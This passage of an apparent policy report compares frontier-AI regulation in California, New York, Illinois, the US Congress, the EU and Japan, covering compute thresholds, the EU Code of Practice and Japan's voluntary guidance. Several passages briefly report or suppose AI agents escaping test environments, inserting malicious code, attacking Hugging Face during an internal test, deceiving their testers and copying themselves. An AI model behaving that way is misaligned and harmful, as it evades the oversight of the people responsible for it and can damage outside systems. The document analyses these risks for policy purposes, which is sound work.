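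New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. It would have barred the release of a model with an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring 100 people or causing $1 billion of damage, and set penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended act follows SB 53 closely, with the same revenue threshold, the same definition of catastrophic risk and a similar duty to publish a framework. But developers have only 72 hours to report a safety incident, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services oversees them, and the penalty for repeat violations is up to $3 million. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

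Illinois brought back one of the duties California had dropped. Its SB 315, which became law in July 2026, requires annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor with access to internal records may be able to tell whether a company follows its published framework, which outsiders can't tell from reading the framework.

### Should a federal law replace the state ones?

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. Lawyers call this pre-emption. In the first attempt to pre-empt state AI laws, in 2025, Senator Ted Cruz proposed stopping states from enforcing them for ten years, without offering federal safety rules in exchange. The Senate removed the proposal from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. An attempt to attach pre-emption to that year's defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times'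 *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

Trump then acted without Congress, issuing an executive order in December 2025 that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened some of their broadband funding. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that a president has no power to cancel state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The White House can still discourage states from passing them. In February 2026 it told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a fellow Republican. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill, which had cleared a House committee without dissent, died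 in the Senate. Fiefia then defeated a sitting state senator in the primary with almost 70 percent of the vote.

In March the White House asked Congress for a law under which states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" (Los Angeles Times, *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation*, 2026). States would keep general laws that prevent fraud and protect children and consumers. David Sacks, Trump's adviser, said 50 different sets of rules threatened innovation and the American lead in AI. In Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026), Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade association, says the cost of inconsistent rules falls hardest on smaller businesses.

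OpenAI proposed a compromise that it called "reverse federalism". As the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes it, Congress would copy the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then pre-empt the states. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft similarly combined binding duties for the largest developers with a three-year bar on state laws about how companies build models.

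More than 200 state legislators, split almost evenly between the parties, asked Congress to remove the bar (Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026)). They warned that technology companies would use it in court to get other state laws struck down. Fiefia, who signed their letter, thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but he objected to the length of the freeze: "Three years is a lifetime in AI." The lawyer Charlie Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought that, as written, its pre-emption would make it do more harm than good (Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*).

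The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is weak for frontier safety. California and New York use the same definition of catastrophic risk, so a company can write one framework for both. Schruers' example of a real conflict was about online safety, where some laws require companies to verify users' ages and others restrict keeping the information needed to do so. Obernolte and Trahan's later bill would remove state laws that largely agree but keep those protecting minors, some of which conflict. The case for a national rule would be stronger if many more states added their own audits and reporting duties.

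### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced that later bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026. It contains the safety provisions of the June draft. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan sets out three tiers of developers. All developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish risk reports and report critical incidents, including a loss of control. Large developers, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years, must also publish a framework and have an annual audit of whether they follow it.

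The strictest duties apply to developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending over the same period. They must hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether their safeguards are good enough, not just whether they follow their own rules. If the organisation finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use, at first for up to 45 days. A company that defied the order would face penalties of up to $10 million a day. Neither California's law nor New York's lets an official stop a model.

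Two details of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) give advocates of safety less reason to accept its pre-emption of state law. First, the bill treats safeguards as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model could pass with a higher risk than a less useful one. Second, officials could raise the compute threshold by regulation, but the bill gives them no power to lower it. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing, as Newsom feared, the bill would not cover those models, but it would still bar states from imposing new audit, transparency and incident-reporting duties to deal with catastrophic risk from them.

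The bill had not passed by early December. According to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, Obernolte hoped in late November that the House would approve an AI bill before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. The bill Vedomosti describes, however, would write the Center for AI Standards and Innovation into law and give it $100 million a year. Those provisions were in the June draft but are not in Trahan's summary of the FRONTIER Act. If the FRONTIER Act has not passed by 3 January, a member will have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority. Trahan has been rewriting it, possibly without Obernolte. Lau and colleagues report that her version would add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement and override only state laws less strict than the federal one.

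Her party will have 56 senators, four short of the 60 usually needed to pass a bill, and Trump can veto whatever passes. The election also gave no clear mandate on long-term risk. In an exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. Many of those voters may have been thinking of their electricity bills rather than long-term risk.

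Under Trahan's version, the courts or a regulator would also have to decide when a state law is stricter than the federal one. New York's 72-hour deadline is easy to compare with another deadline, but a state law that requires more audits and gives companies longer to report an incident would be harder to rank.

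## The European Union: systemic risk written into law

The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable models to look for severe risks and reduce them. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to penalise those that don't. None of the other three governments had a comparable national law in December 2026. The Commission's original 2021 draft dealt with uses of AI, and the rules on the most capable models came out of a dispute that stalled the negotiations in late 2023.

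### Why the Commission wants binding duties

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, argues for legislation on the grounds that competition is now so tough that companies may release products they haven't tested enough. The Polish broadcaster TVN24 reports her warning in *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*.

A company that tests for longer may lose customers to a rival that doesn't wait, just as it might if it slowed down alone. A voluntary promise doesn't solve this, since either company can drop it when the other gets ahead. A legal duty on both companies gives each a financial reason to run the tests, provided that the penalty for skipping them costs more than the delay.

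Because testing is expensive, the Commission wants duties to grow with the danger, so that a start-up with a translation tool does not have the same duties as OpenAI. To enforce these duties against foreign companies, the Commission relies on the size of the European market, since an American or Chinese developer that wants European customers has to follow European rules. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI regulation, lists "market-shaping power" among the advantages that the EU has and the United Kingdom lacks.

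A developer can also stay out of the EU market, and some already delay or withhold releases there. Staying out would spare Europeans a badly designed product but give them little protection from a model that escapes its developer's control in California and spreads to computers elsewhere. The argument about competition is sound for companies that sell in Europe, but it does not cover a company that trains a dangerous model elsewhere and never offers it to Europeans.

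### From uses of AI to the models behind them

The Commission's draft sorted AI by use. The developer of a hiring tool, for example, would have had to check the training data, keep records and allow for human oversight. This approach works badly for a model that can write letters, produce software and rank job applicants. The model's developer could claim to have no particular use in mind, and a small company that turned the model into a hiring tool would then have to vouch for training data it had never seen.

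The member states, which negotiate EU laws in the Council, at first leaned towards leaving general-purpose AI out. France proposed including it in 2022, when it chaired the talks. In December that year, the week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Council agreed to apply some of the high-risk rules to general-purpose systems that customers might put to high-risk uses.

The Future of Life Institute campaigned to include general-purpose AI, and critics of the extinction argument agreed. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, published a brief against exempting general-purpose AI. More than 50 people and organisations, including Timnit Gebru, backed it, fearing that an exemption would let the largest companies pass responsibility to their customers. Google and Microsoft argued that the strictest duties should fall on whoever put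 a model to a high-risk use, and OpenAI told officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system.

The inclusion of general-purpose AI in the law is on its own weak evidence that the EU was taking up long-term risk, because people with such different worries wanted it there. A letter of 17 April 2023 is better evidence. In it, twelve members of the European Parliament working on the Act replied to the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause. They thought parts of the call alarmist but agreed that powerful AI needed urgent political attention, and promised to write rules for its development into the Act.

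The Parliament adopted its version on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions. The text required developers of foundation models, among other duties, to achieve appropriate levels of "corrigibility". In AI safety, that word means that a system does not resist when people correct it or switch it off. The Parliament did not define the word, and some members may have understood it simply as the ability to fix errors.

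### Von der Leyen's speech and the December compromise

On 13 September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen (2023), the president of the Commission, read the extinction statement in her annual State of the Union address to the Parliament. She attributed it to "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts" and said the time left to guide the technology responsibly was shrinking. She asked for a global framework with three pillars: guardrails, governance and guiding innovation. For guardrails, she urged legislators to adopt the AI Act as soon as possible. For governance, she proposed an international scientific panel on AI, modelled on the one for climate change.

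Thomas Mangin of the news service Agence Europe connected the speech with the negotiations between the Parliament and the Council, due to resume on 2 October. Von der Leyen had given the risk of extinction as a reason to finish a particular law. That puts the EU on the third step of the scale of uptake, a stated reason for policy. But the Commission had proposed the law two years before the extinction statement, so fear of extinction was a reason to hurry and cannot have been the original motive. She did not ask for any specific rule about the most capable models.

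In November the French, German and Italian governments opposed binding rules for foundation models, and talks broke down. In a joint paper they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish standard information about each model and would face no sanctions at first. The three governments argued that the risk lay in how people applied AI, not in the technology itself, and they didn't want to impose untested rules. They also had companies to protect, notably Mistral AI in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, advised Mistral and owned shares in it.

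They reasonably worried that rules would give large American companies, which could afford the lawyers, an advantage over the European start-ups trying to catch up. Their point about applications resembles one of Governor Newsom's objections to California's bill a year later, and it is weak for the same reason when the danger is loss of control.

The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023. All developers of general-purpose models would have to document their models, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models would have extra duties. By outside estimates, GPT-4 was above the threshold for these duties but no European model was, so European companies were spared for the time being. The deal also kept the codes that the three governments had wanted instead of binding rules,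 but as a way for companies to show that they complied with the rules.

In February 2024, before the Parliament's final vote, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. Some members of the Parliament complained that they had made concessions to protect a European company that was working with Microsoft. The Parliament still approved the Act by a large majority on 13 March, and the Act entered into force on 1 August.

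### What counts as systemic risk

The Act's category for the most capable models is "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text as of 27 July 2026, a model belongs in this category if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that it is equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can decide that a model is equivalent on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, and it considers other evidence, such as the model's size, training data, test performance, autonomy and number of users.

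High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A model's status therefore depends partly on what other models can do, as it does under the British definition of frontier AI. The European Commission explains in a set of questions and answers that the models in the category may change as the state of the art advances and society adapts. For example, a model that finds software flaws is less dangerous once defenders have used similar models to repair them. That reasoning is weaker for biological weapons, because hospitals and vaccine makers may take much longer to adapt than programmers.

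*Recital 110*, in the Act's preamble, gives examples of the risks legislators had in mind. They include "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", models that copy themselves or train other models, deliberate misuse, major accidents and the spread of false or discriminatory content. Recitals create no duties of their own, but they guide courts and regulators in interpreting the articles. This one links the Act's duties to loss of control and recursive self-improvement in language close to the AI safety community's, although these are only two items on a long list.

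A developer whose model reaches the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. It may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but it has to supply the evidence. If the model stays in the category, its developer must:

- evaluate it with up-to-date methods, including tests in which people try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including their sources
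- keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattacks and theft

These duties also apply to developers who publish their models' weights. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the paperwork for ordinary models, but not for models with systemic risk.

### How to calculate training compute

A developer can estimate the operations used in training from two numbers. One is the number of parameters in the model, and the other is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) it processes during training. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. So the total is roughly:

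operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the European threshold. Training the same model on about 24 trillion tokens would cross it, so the number of training tokens matters as much as the size of the model.

The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is almost four times the European threshold but well under the 10^26 that California, New York and the proposed FRONTIER Act use. A developer could therefore have duties under the EU's rules on severe risk for a model that none of those American rules cover.

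Compute is a practical measure because a developer can calculate it before training begins, when nobody can yet test what the model will do. Training costs also rise with compute. The Commission estimates that training at the threshold costs tens of millions of euros, so a university or small business is unlikely to cross it by accident. But compute is only a rough measure of danger, and the threshold misses some dangerous models for several reasons.

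Some models use only a fraction of their parameters to process each token. DeepSeek-V3, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in December 2024, uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about a third of the threshold. DeepSeek nonetheless reported results close to those of leading American models.

Training methods also improve. If the computation needed for a given level of performance halved every year (an assumption for illustration), a developer could match the 405-billion-parameter model after two years with about 9.5 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. A model may perform much better on hard problems when it uses more computation for each answer. That computation comes after training, so it does not count towards the threshold. Tools that the developer adds later, such as a web browser or a command line,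 do not count either.

The threshold can also cover too many models, because as computing gets cheaper, more companies will cross it with models far behind the leading ones. The Act lets the Commission amend the threshold to keep up with technical progress, and Article 51 does not limit it to raising the figure, whereas the FRONTIER Act would not allow officials to lower theirs. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, which is the best remedy for a case like DeepSeek's. To use that power, officials must find out what a model can do, which requires staff who can test it.

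### Loss of control in the Code of Practice

The Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, but does not specify which tests to run or how much risk is acceptable. The Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, supplies much of the detail. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to developers of models with systemic risk.

Independent experts led the drafting, and more than a thousand participants commented. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk. Markus Anderljung, whose 2023 paper had helped make "frontier AI" a policy term, was vice-chair of the group on companies' internal governance. People who had worked on catastrophic risk for years therefore had a direct part in explaining what a European law required. Member states and companies also commented on the drafts, so the text does not reflect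 only these experts' views.

The Code names four risks that developers must always examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Its definition of loss of control lists self-improvement and models that create or improve other AI systems without human direction as possible sources. A developer that relies on this chapter to show that it complies with the Act can't exclude loss of control from its safety work as too speculative.

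For loss of control, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. The developer writes a safety framework that defines levels of risk, mostly in terms of what a model can do, and states which levels it will not accept.
2. It describes how a model might escape human direction, for instance by deceiving the people who test it.
3. It tests the model for the abilities and tendencies involved, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
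4. It compares the result with its framework, leaving a margin for error.
5. If the risk is unacceptable, it adds safeguards, or it holds back, restricts or withdraws the model.
6. It sends the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a report explaining why it considers the remaining risk acceptable.

Developers must also bring in outside evaluators in most cases, and run simpler tests at intervals during development. If a model's weights leave the company, including when the model has copied itself, the developer must send a first report within five days.

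The fourth step depends on limits that the developer chose, a weakness the Code shares with California's law. The sixth step partly makes up for this, because a developer in the EU must persuade officials that its framework meets the Act's requirements. But no one can reliably estimate the probability that a future model will escape control, so officials and companies could argue about these reports for a long time without settling the matter.

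### The companies that signed and the ones that refused

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Code. Signing is voluntary, but a company that stays out still has to show by other means that it meets its legal duties under the Act, and the Commission has warned such companies to expect more questions.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It called the copyright rules an over-reach and said other parts of the Code would harm innovation. None of the large Chinese developers was on the first list of signatories.

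Neither Meta nor xAI singled out the treatment of loss of control in its public explanation. xAI's choice of chapter even suggests that copyright was the greater obstacle. Kaplan's second complaint is more serious for the safety chapter, because the Act never mentions "power-seeking" or safety frameworks with levels of risk. The drafters could reply that a duty to assess and reduce risk means little until somebody specifies the risks and the method. If Meta thinks they specified too much, it can use its own method and defend it before the Commission, and eventually in court.

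### What the Commission can do since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) lists powers to evaluate models, restrict their availability and fine developers. The Commission can also demand documents, appoint outside experts to evaluate a model, and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market. By the end of August 2026, it had used the mildest of these powers, sending developers its first requests for information.

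The EU reached the fifth step of the scale, a binding duty with penalties, seven months after California. Recital 110 provides the necessary link to long-term risk, and the Code makes that link explicit. Developers of models on the market before August 2025, such as Llama 3.1, have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission has few people to do this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) counts 36 staff in the unit that evaluates models. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a *New York Times* estimate of about 40 people in the AI Office's safety unit. A team of that size can read reports and ask questions, but it would struggle to repeat every major developer's tests.

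The scientific panel, whose 60 members include Bengio, can advise officials. Its chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, was the founding executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The panel's role goes beyond advice because its alerts can lead the Commission to put a model in the systemic-risk category, though the Commission makes the decision.

The Act is also unclear about models that a company has not yet released. It excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, yet it also requires developers to reduce systemic risks from a model's development. One possible reading is that a developer must review the development of any model it releases, while a model it never releases stays outside the law. Some of the most capable systems would then go unsupervised, because companies use them internally for months.

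This problem became public when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on sale. The official's reading makes practical sense, but under it the law begins to apply only after containment has failed, which is too late for duties that might prevent an escape.

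### What the omnibus law changed

While these powers were taking effect, the EU postponed other parts of the Act. Its Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. The Omnibus delays the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing until 2 December 2027, as The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. It delays the rules for AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts until 2 August 2028.

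It also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) notes that they can cover a general-purpose image generator if its developer fails to take adequate precautions against foreseeable misuse.

The omnibus did not change the 10^25 threshold, and the Commission received its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on the original date. The rules most relevant to loss of control therefore came into force while those on hiring and credit were delayed. Legislators attributed the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The rules on general-purpose models depended on neither, since developers could follow the Code and the Commission was the enforcer. The difference in timing thus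 doesn't show that legislators cared more about long-term risk.

### Calls to slow down since September 2026

Von der Leyen returned to the subject in her State of the Union address on 16 September 2026. She warned about recursive self-improvement, in which models help build more capable versions of themselves, and cited AI agents that had escaped their test environments or inserted malicious code. This was more specific than the warning she had quoted from others three years earlier. Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026) reports that she wanted frontier AI development to slow down.

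Her proposals were much milder than her warning. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) lists a meeting with the main developers on how Europe can "support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier", and continued work with partner countries on evaluating models and giving early warning. She called the AI Act crucial, according to Eunews' *AI and climate* (2026), but did not propose to strengthen it. This is an odd position for the Commission. If competition makes voluntary promises about testing unreliable, it should make voluntary promises to slow down even less reliable, because a company loses more by slowing down than by testing.

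The Commission has a practical reason for beginning with the companies. The Act doesn't let it set the pace of research in California. It could keep a model off the European market, but the developer could still use it to build the next one.

Europe would also lose less from the slowdown than the United States would. In *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech*, Soares and Jahangir (2026) point out that in 2025 the Commission described European AI as essential to the continent's independence. In 2026 von der Leyen said that Europe could get the greatest value from frontier technology without developing it. A government that is no longer trying to lead in AI gives up little by asking the leaders to slow down. However, Virkkunen still calls building European models faster the top priority, so that Europe does not depend on American and Chinese ones.

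Uuk cites a late-September *New York Times* report that von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to tighten regulation. They feared the economic and geopolitical consequences if other countries did not follow. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from von der Leyen's party, thought the Commission was too slow. He said its enforcement of the duty to keep models under control was "not on the level" he would like, and that it had neglected liability, the question of who pays when AI causes harm.

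Virkkunen defended the existing law. She said its rules covered the whole life of a model and that the EU had enough tools to deal with systems that escape control, the Arabic-language news site Arab48 reported in October. By late November, civil society groups were urging national leaders to support full enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The AI Office had also begun to review how far companies were automating AI research, the development von der Leyen had warned about.

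Other members of the Parliament have proposed adding liability rules to the Act. Such rules could make a company pay for the damage when an unreleased model escapes, without anyone having to decide whether the model was still in testing. They would also give companies a reason to prevent accidents that regulators hadn't foreseen. But a company can't pay out more than it owns, so the threat of damages is weakest for the largest catastrophes.

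## Japan: voluntary guidance and international coordination

Japan's government has published guidance for AI developers since 2017 and has never attached penalties to it. The country's first AI law, which parliament passed in May 2025, added none. Official texts vary in how much they address long-term risk. As G7 chair in 2023, Japan oversaw a code of conduct that covers the risk of models copying themselves, but its own national plans of 2025 and 2026 deal mainly with misuse and accidents, especially cyberattacks.

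### Why the government prefers guidance

Hiroki Habuka argues in CSIS's *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation* that it is reasonable for Japan to rely largely on the laws it has, because AI mostly makes familiar dangers worse. Someone who clones a voice to trick a pensioner out of her savings, for example, commits fraud under any circumstances. Where AI doesn't fit an industry's rules, legislators can change them, as Japan did in 2020 when it changed its safety rules to allow unmanned vehicles on public roads. This approach leaves harmless uses alone and keeps strict rules for fields where a malfunction could kill somebody.

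Officials can also change guidance much faster than legislators can change a statute. The Cabinet Office consulted the public on a draft guideline from 5 to 11 December 2025. Ministers adopted the final text on 19 December as the Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters' *Guideline for Ensuring the Appropriateness of Research & Development and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-Related Technology* (2025). The EU's AI Act took more than three years from the Commission's draft to entry into force.

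Japan also has little power to set rules for the rest of the world. CSIS notes that Japan cannot create standards through its weight in the industry, as the United States can, or drive formal standard-setting, as the EU does. Japanese companies sell in both American and European markets, and they save money if one risk assessment satisfies both. Japan therefore gains more by persuading others to make their rules compatible than by adding a third set.

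These arguments are strong for misuse and weaker for loss of control. Fraud law works because there is a person to prosecute and a victim to complain. If a model hides a flaw from the people testing it, perhaps nobody has broken a law and nobody outside the company knows. Existing law also acts mainly after the harm, which is too late for a catastrophe people can't recover from. Guidance depends on goodwill, and CSIS concedes that malicious actors will ignore it and that it often fails to reach smaller companies.

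Some defenders of the Japanese approach accept such a limit. Kyoko Yoshinaga of Keio University, who helped draft the government's guidelines for business, thinks AGI would require tougher regulation, according to Transformer's *Japan's unusual approach to AI policy*. Her position is consistent if officials can tell in time that AGI is close, which requires a body able to test the leading models.

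### The summary of issues and the Hiroshima Process

On 26 May 2023, the AI Strategy Council, a new group of experts advising the Cabinet, published a "tentative summary" of the issues. This was four days before the Center for AI Safety announced its statement on extinction. The summary listed seven concerns, none of them about systems escaping human control: leaks of confidential and personal data, the use of AI to make crime easier, disinformation, more sophisticated cyberattacks, the use of generative AI in schools, copyright and unemployment.

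The summary still marked a change, because earlier Japanese strategies had said little about any risk. It called for "guardrails" (ガードレール) alongside the promotion of AI, as Yusuke Iino of the economy ministry notes in *AI事業者ガイドライン(第1.0版)について* (2024), a presentation on the later business guidelines. The Council wanted companies to build the guardrails voluntarily.

Japan used its G7 presidency to launch the Hiroshima AI Process at the leaders' summit in May 2023. On 30 October 2023 the G7 published a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. The first of its eleven actions is for developers to identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life, using both internal and independent testing. The code lists risks that deserve attention, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, bias, threats to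 democratic values, and a chain reaction that could affect an entire city. It also lists the risk of models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models".

That item covers one route to loss of control and a form of recursive self-improvement. The list closely follows the commitments that American companies made to the White House in July 2023, so its wording did not originate in Japan. A very similar list later appeared in Recital 110 of the EU's AI Act, which attributes it to "international approaches". A voluntary text negotiated under a Japanese chair therefore probably helped shape the explanation of a binding European law, which is good evidence that Japan's strategy of compatibility can work. The code is much weaker evidence that Japanese officials feared self-replication, because they had to agree it with six other governments and the EU.

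In February 2025, the G7 began a reporting framework in which developers answer the same questions about how they manage risk, so that their practices can be compared. Japan's Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters counted 24 organisations that had answered by December 2025, and 60 countries and regions in a "Friends Group" that supports the process. Companies face no penalty for not answering, and joining the Friends Group doesn't oblige a government to regulate.

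### The institute and the business guidelines

Japan announced an AI safety institute in December 2023, a month after the British and American governments announced theirs. The Japan AI Safety Institute opened in February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry.

The institute's early work was mostly about ordinary products. In September 2024 it published a guide to evaluating AI safety, which would be useful to a company about to release a chatbot to customers. The guide lists ten points to check, including toxic output, misinformation, fairness, privacy, security, robustness and high-risk use. Loss of control is not one of them, although a tester looking for high-risk or unintended uses might find some of the relevant abilities.

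In April 2024 two ministries published the AI Guidelines for Business, which merged and updated three older sets of guidance: the 2017 guidelines on developing AI, the 2019 guidelines on using it and the economy ministry's 2022 guidelines on managing it within a company. CSIS says the new guidelines are in line with the Hiroshima code. The ministries revised them in March 2025.

### The bill the ruling party outlined in 2024

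For a few months in 2024, Japan seemed about to regulate the most capable models by law. In February a team from the ruling Liberal Democratic Party published an outline of a bill that would require companies to notify the government about advanced AI systems and report on them. These requirements resembled Biden's reporting duty, which the American government had begun to enforce in January. In May a white paper by the Cabinet Office's AI strategy team also recommended new rules for large foundation models.

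According to CSIS, the party wanted above all to keep Japan from being criticized for having inadequate laws if advanced AI caused problems elsewhere in the world. Fear of the models themselves was apparently not its motive. Politicians with either motive could support the same bill, but if other countries stopped regulating, those worried about criticism would lose their main reason for it, while those afraid of the models would still want the reports.

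Japan, like other countries, changed course. By December 2024 officials had outlined a different law, whose first principle was to keep Japan capable of developing AI and to make its industry more competitive. An expert group's interim report of 4 February 2025 then recommended relying on existing laws and voluntary measures, with a new government body to collect information but no sanctions.

Habuka attributes the reversal to the complexity of the risks, the difficulty of testing advanced models, Trump's repeal of Biden's order and the Liberal Democratic Party's loss of its majority in October 2024. The repeal itself can't have been decisive, because the group had published its draft before Trump took office, though he had promised the repeal during his campaign. The change fits the motive that CSIS reports, but a government without a majority might have dropped an ambitious bill anyway.

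The interim report also rejected special rules for large models, saying that any future regulation should depend on actual risk rather than size. This approach avoids the main weakness of compute thresholds, which is that they can miss a small but dangerous model, but it requires someone to measure each model's risk. The Japanese institute had little capacity to do that in early 2025, and no company was obliged to help it.

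### What the AI Promotion Act sets up

Parliament passed the Act on 28 May 2025, and it came fully into force in September. It is what Japanese lawyers call a basic law, which establishes principles and responsibilities and leaves the details to later plans and guidelines. The Act:

- creates an Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters, made up of the whole Cabinet and led by the Prime Minister
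- requires the government to adopt a national AI plan
- requires it to write guidelines consistent with international norms
- has it study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and advise companies on the basis of what it finds
- gives companies, including foreign ones, a duty to cooperate with the government's measures

The last item is a legal duty, but the state can't fine or otherwise penalise a company that ignores it. The Act therefore does not reach the fifth step on the scale of uptake. While the government was preparing the bill, Shigeru Ishiba, then Prime Minister, told parliament that it would begin with guidance and take stronger measures if that proved insufficient.

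Supporters of Japan's voluntary approach expect companies to comply in large part to protect their reputations. Transformer gives the example of a student who built an application that supposedly identified autism from photographs and had to remove it after a public backlash. The backlash worked because anyone could see what the application did. The public can't react in the same way to a model that a company uses only internally, or to a test result that the company keeps secret.

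In the December 2025 Guideline, ministers expect companies to set up a process for finding and managing risks, be reasonably open about training data, prevent crime and "unintended operations or malfunctions", and plan for system failures. They consider it desirable for companies to combine their own tests with independent ones. They also refer companies to the Hiroshima code, which includes an item on self-replication.

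The Guideline applies to businesses that develop and provide AI products and services, and to research institutes when they provide AI they have developed to third parties. It does not cover a laboratory that trains a dangerous model but never offers it to anyone, and neither did the 2017 guidelines. The other governments' rules have similar gaps, but this one is less excusable because voluntary guidance places little burden on developers and ministers could have extended it without going back to parliament.

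Ministries and trade bodies circulate the Guideline. In March 2026, for example, the health ministry asked the Japan Hospital Association to tell its members about it. This approach takes few resources to reach thousands of hospitals, but it is of little help with the handful of foreign companies that build the most capable models.

### The Basic Plan and its revision

On 23 December 2025, the Cabinet adopted the first national plan under the Act, the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025). The plan criticised the Japanese for using AI too little and investing too little in it, and set out to make Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world". It sorted risks into three groups: technical risks such as false output, social risks ranging from discrimination to environmental damage, and national security risks such as cyberattacks. Ministers wanted to reduce these risks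 partly because public anxiety discouraged people from trying AI.

The plan's most concrete safety measure was to immediately double the AI Safety Institute's staff, with the British institute's roughly 200 people as the benchmark. Ministers did not say how many people the Japanese institute already employed, so it is unclear how close doubling would bring it to the British one's size. Four days earlier, a Liberal Democratic Party committee had asked for more. It wanted developers around the world to commission the institute to evaluate their frontier models before release, and the institute to sign agreements with the main companies.

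On 14 July 2026 the Cabinet approved a second plan. Journalists linked it to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic had released the model to selected users on 7 April. Asia Today, citing the newspaper *Mainichi*, called it the direct trigger for the change in policy.

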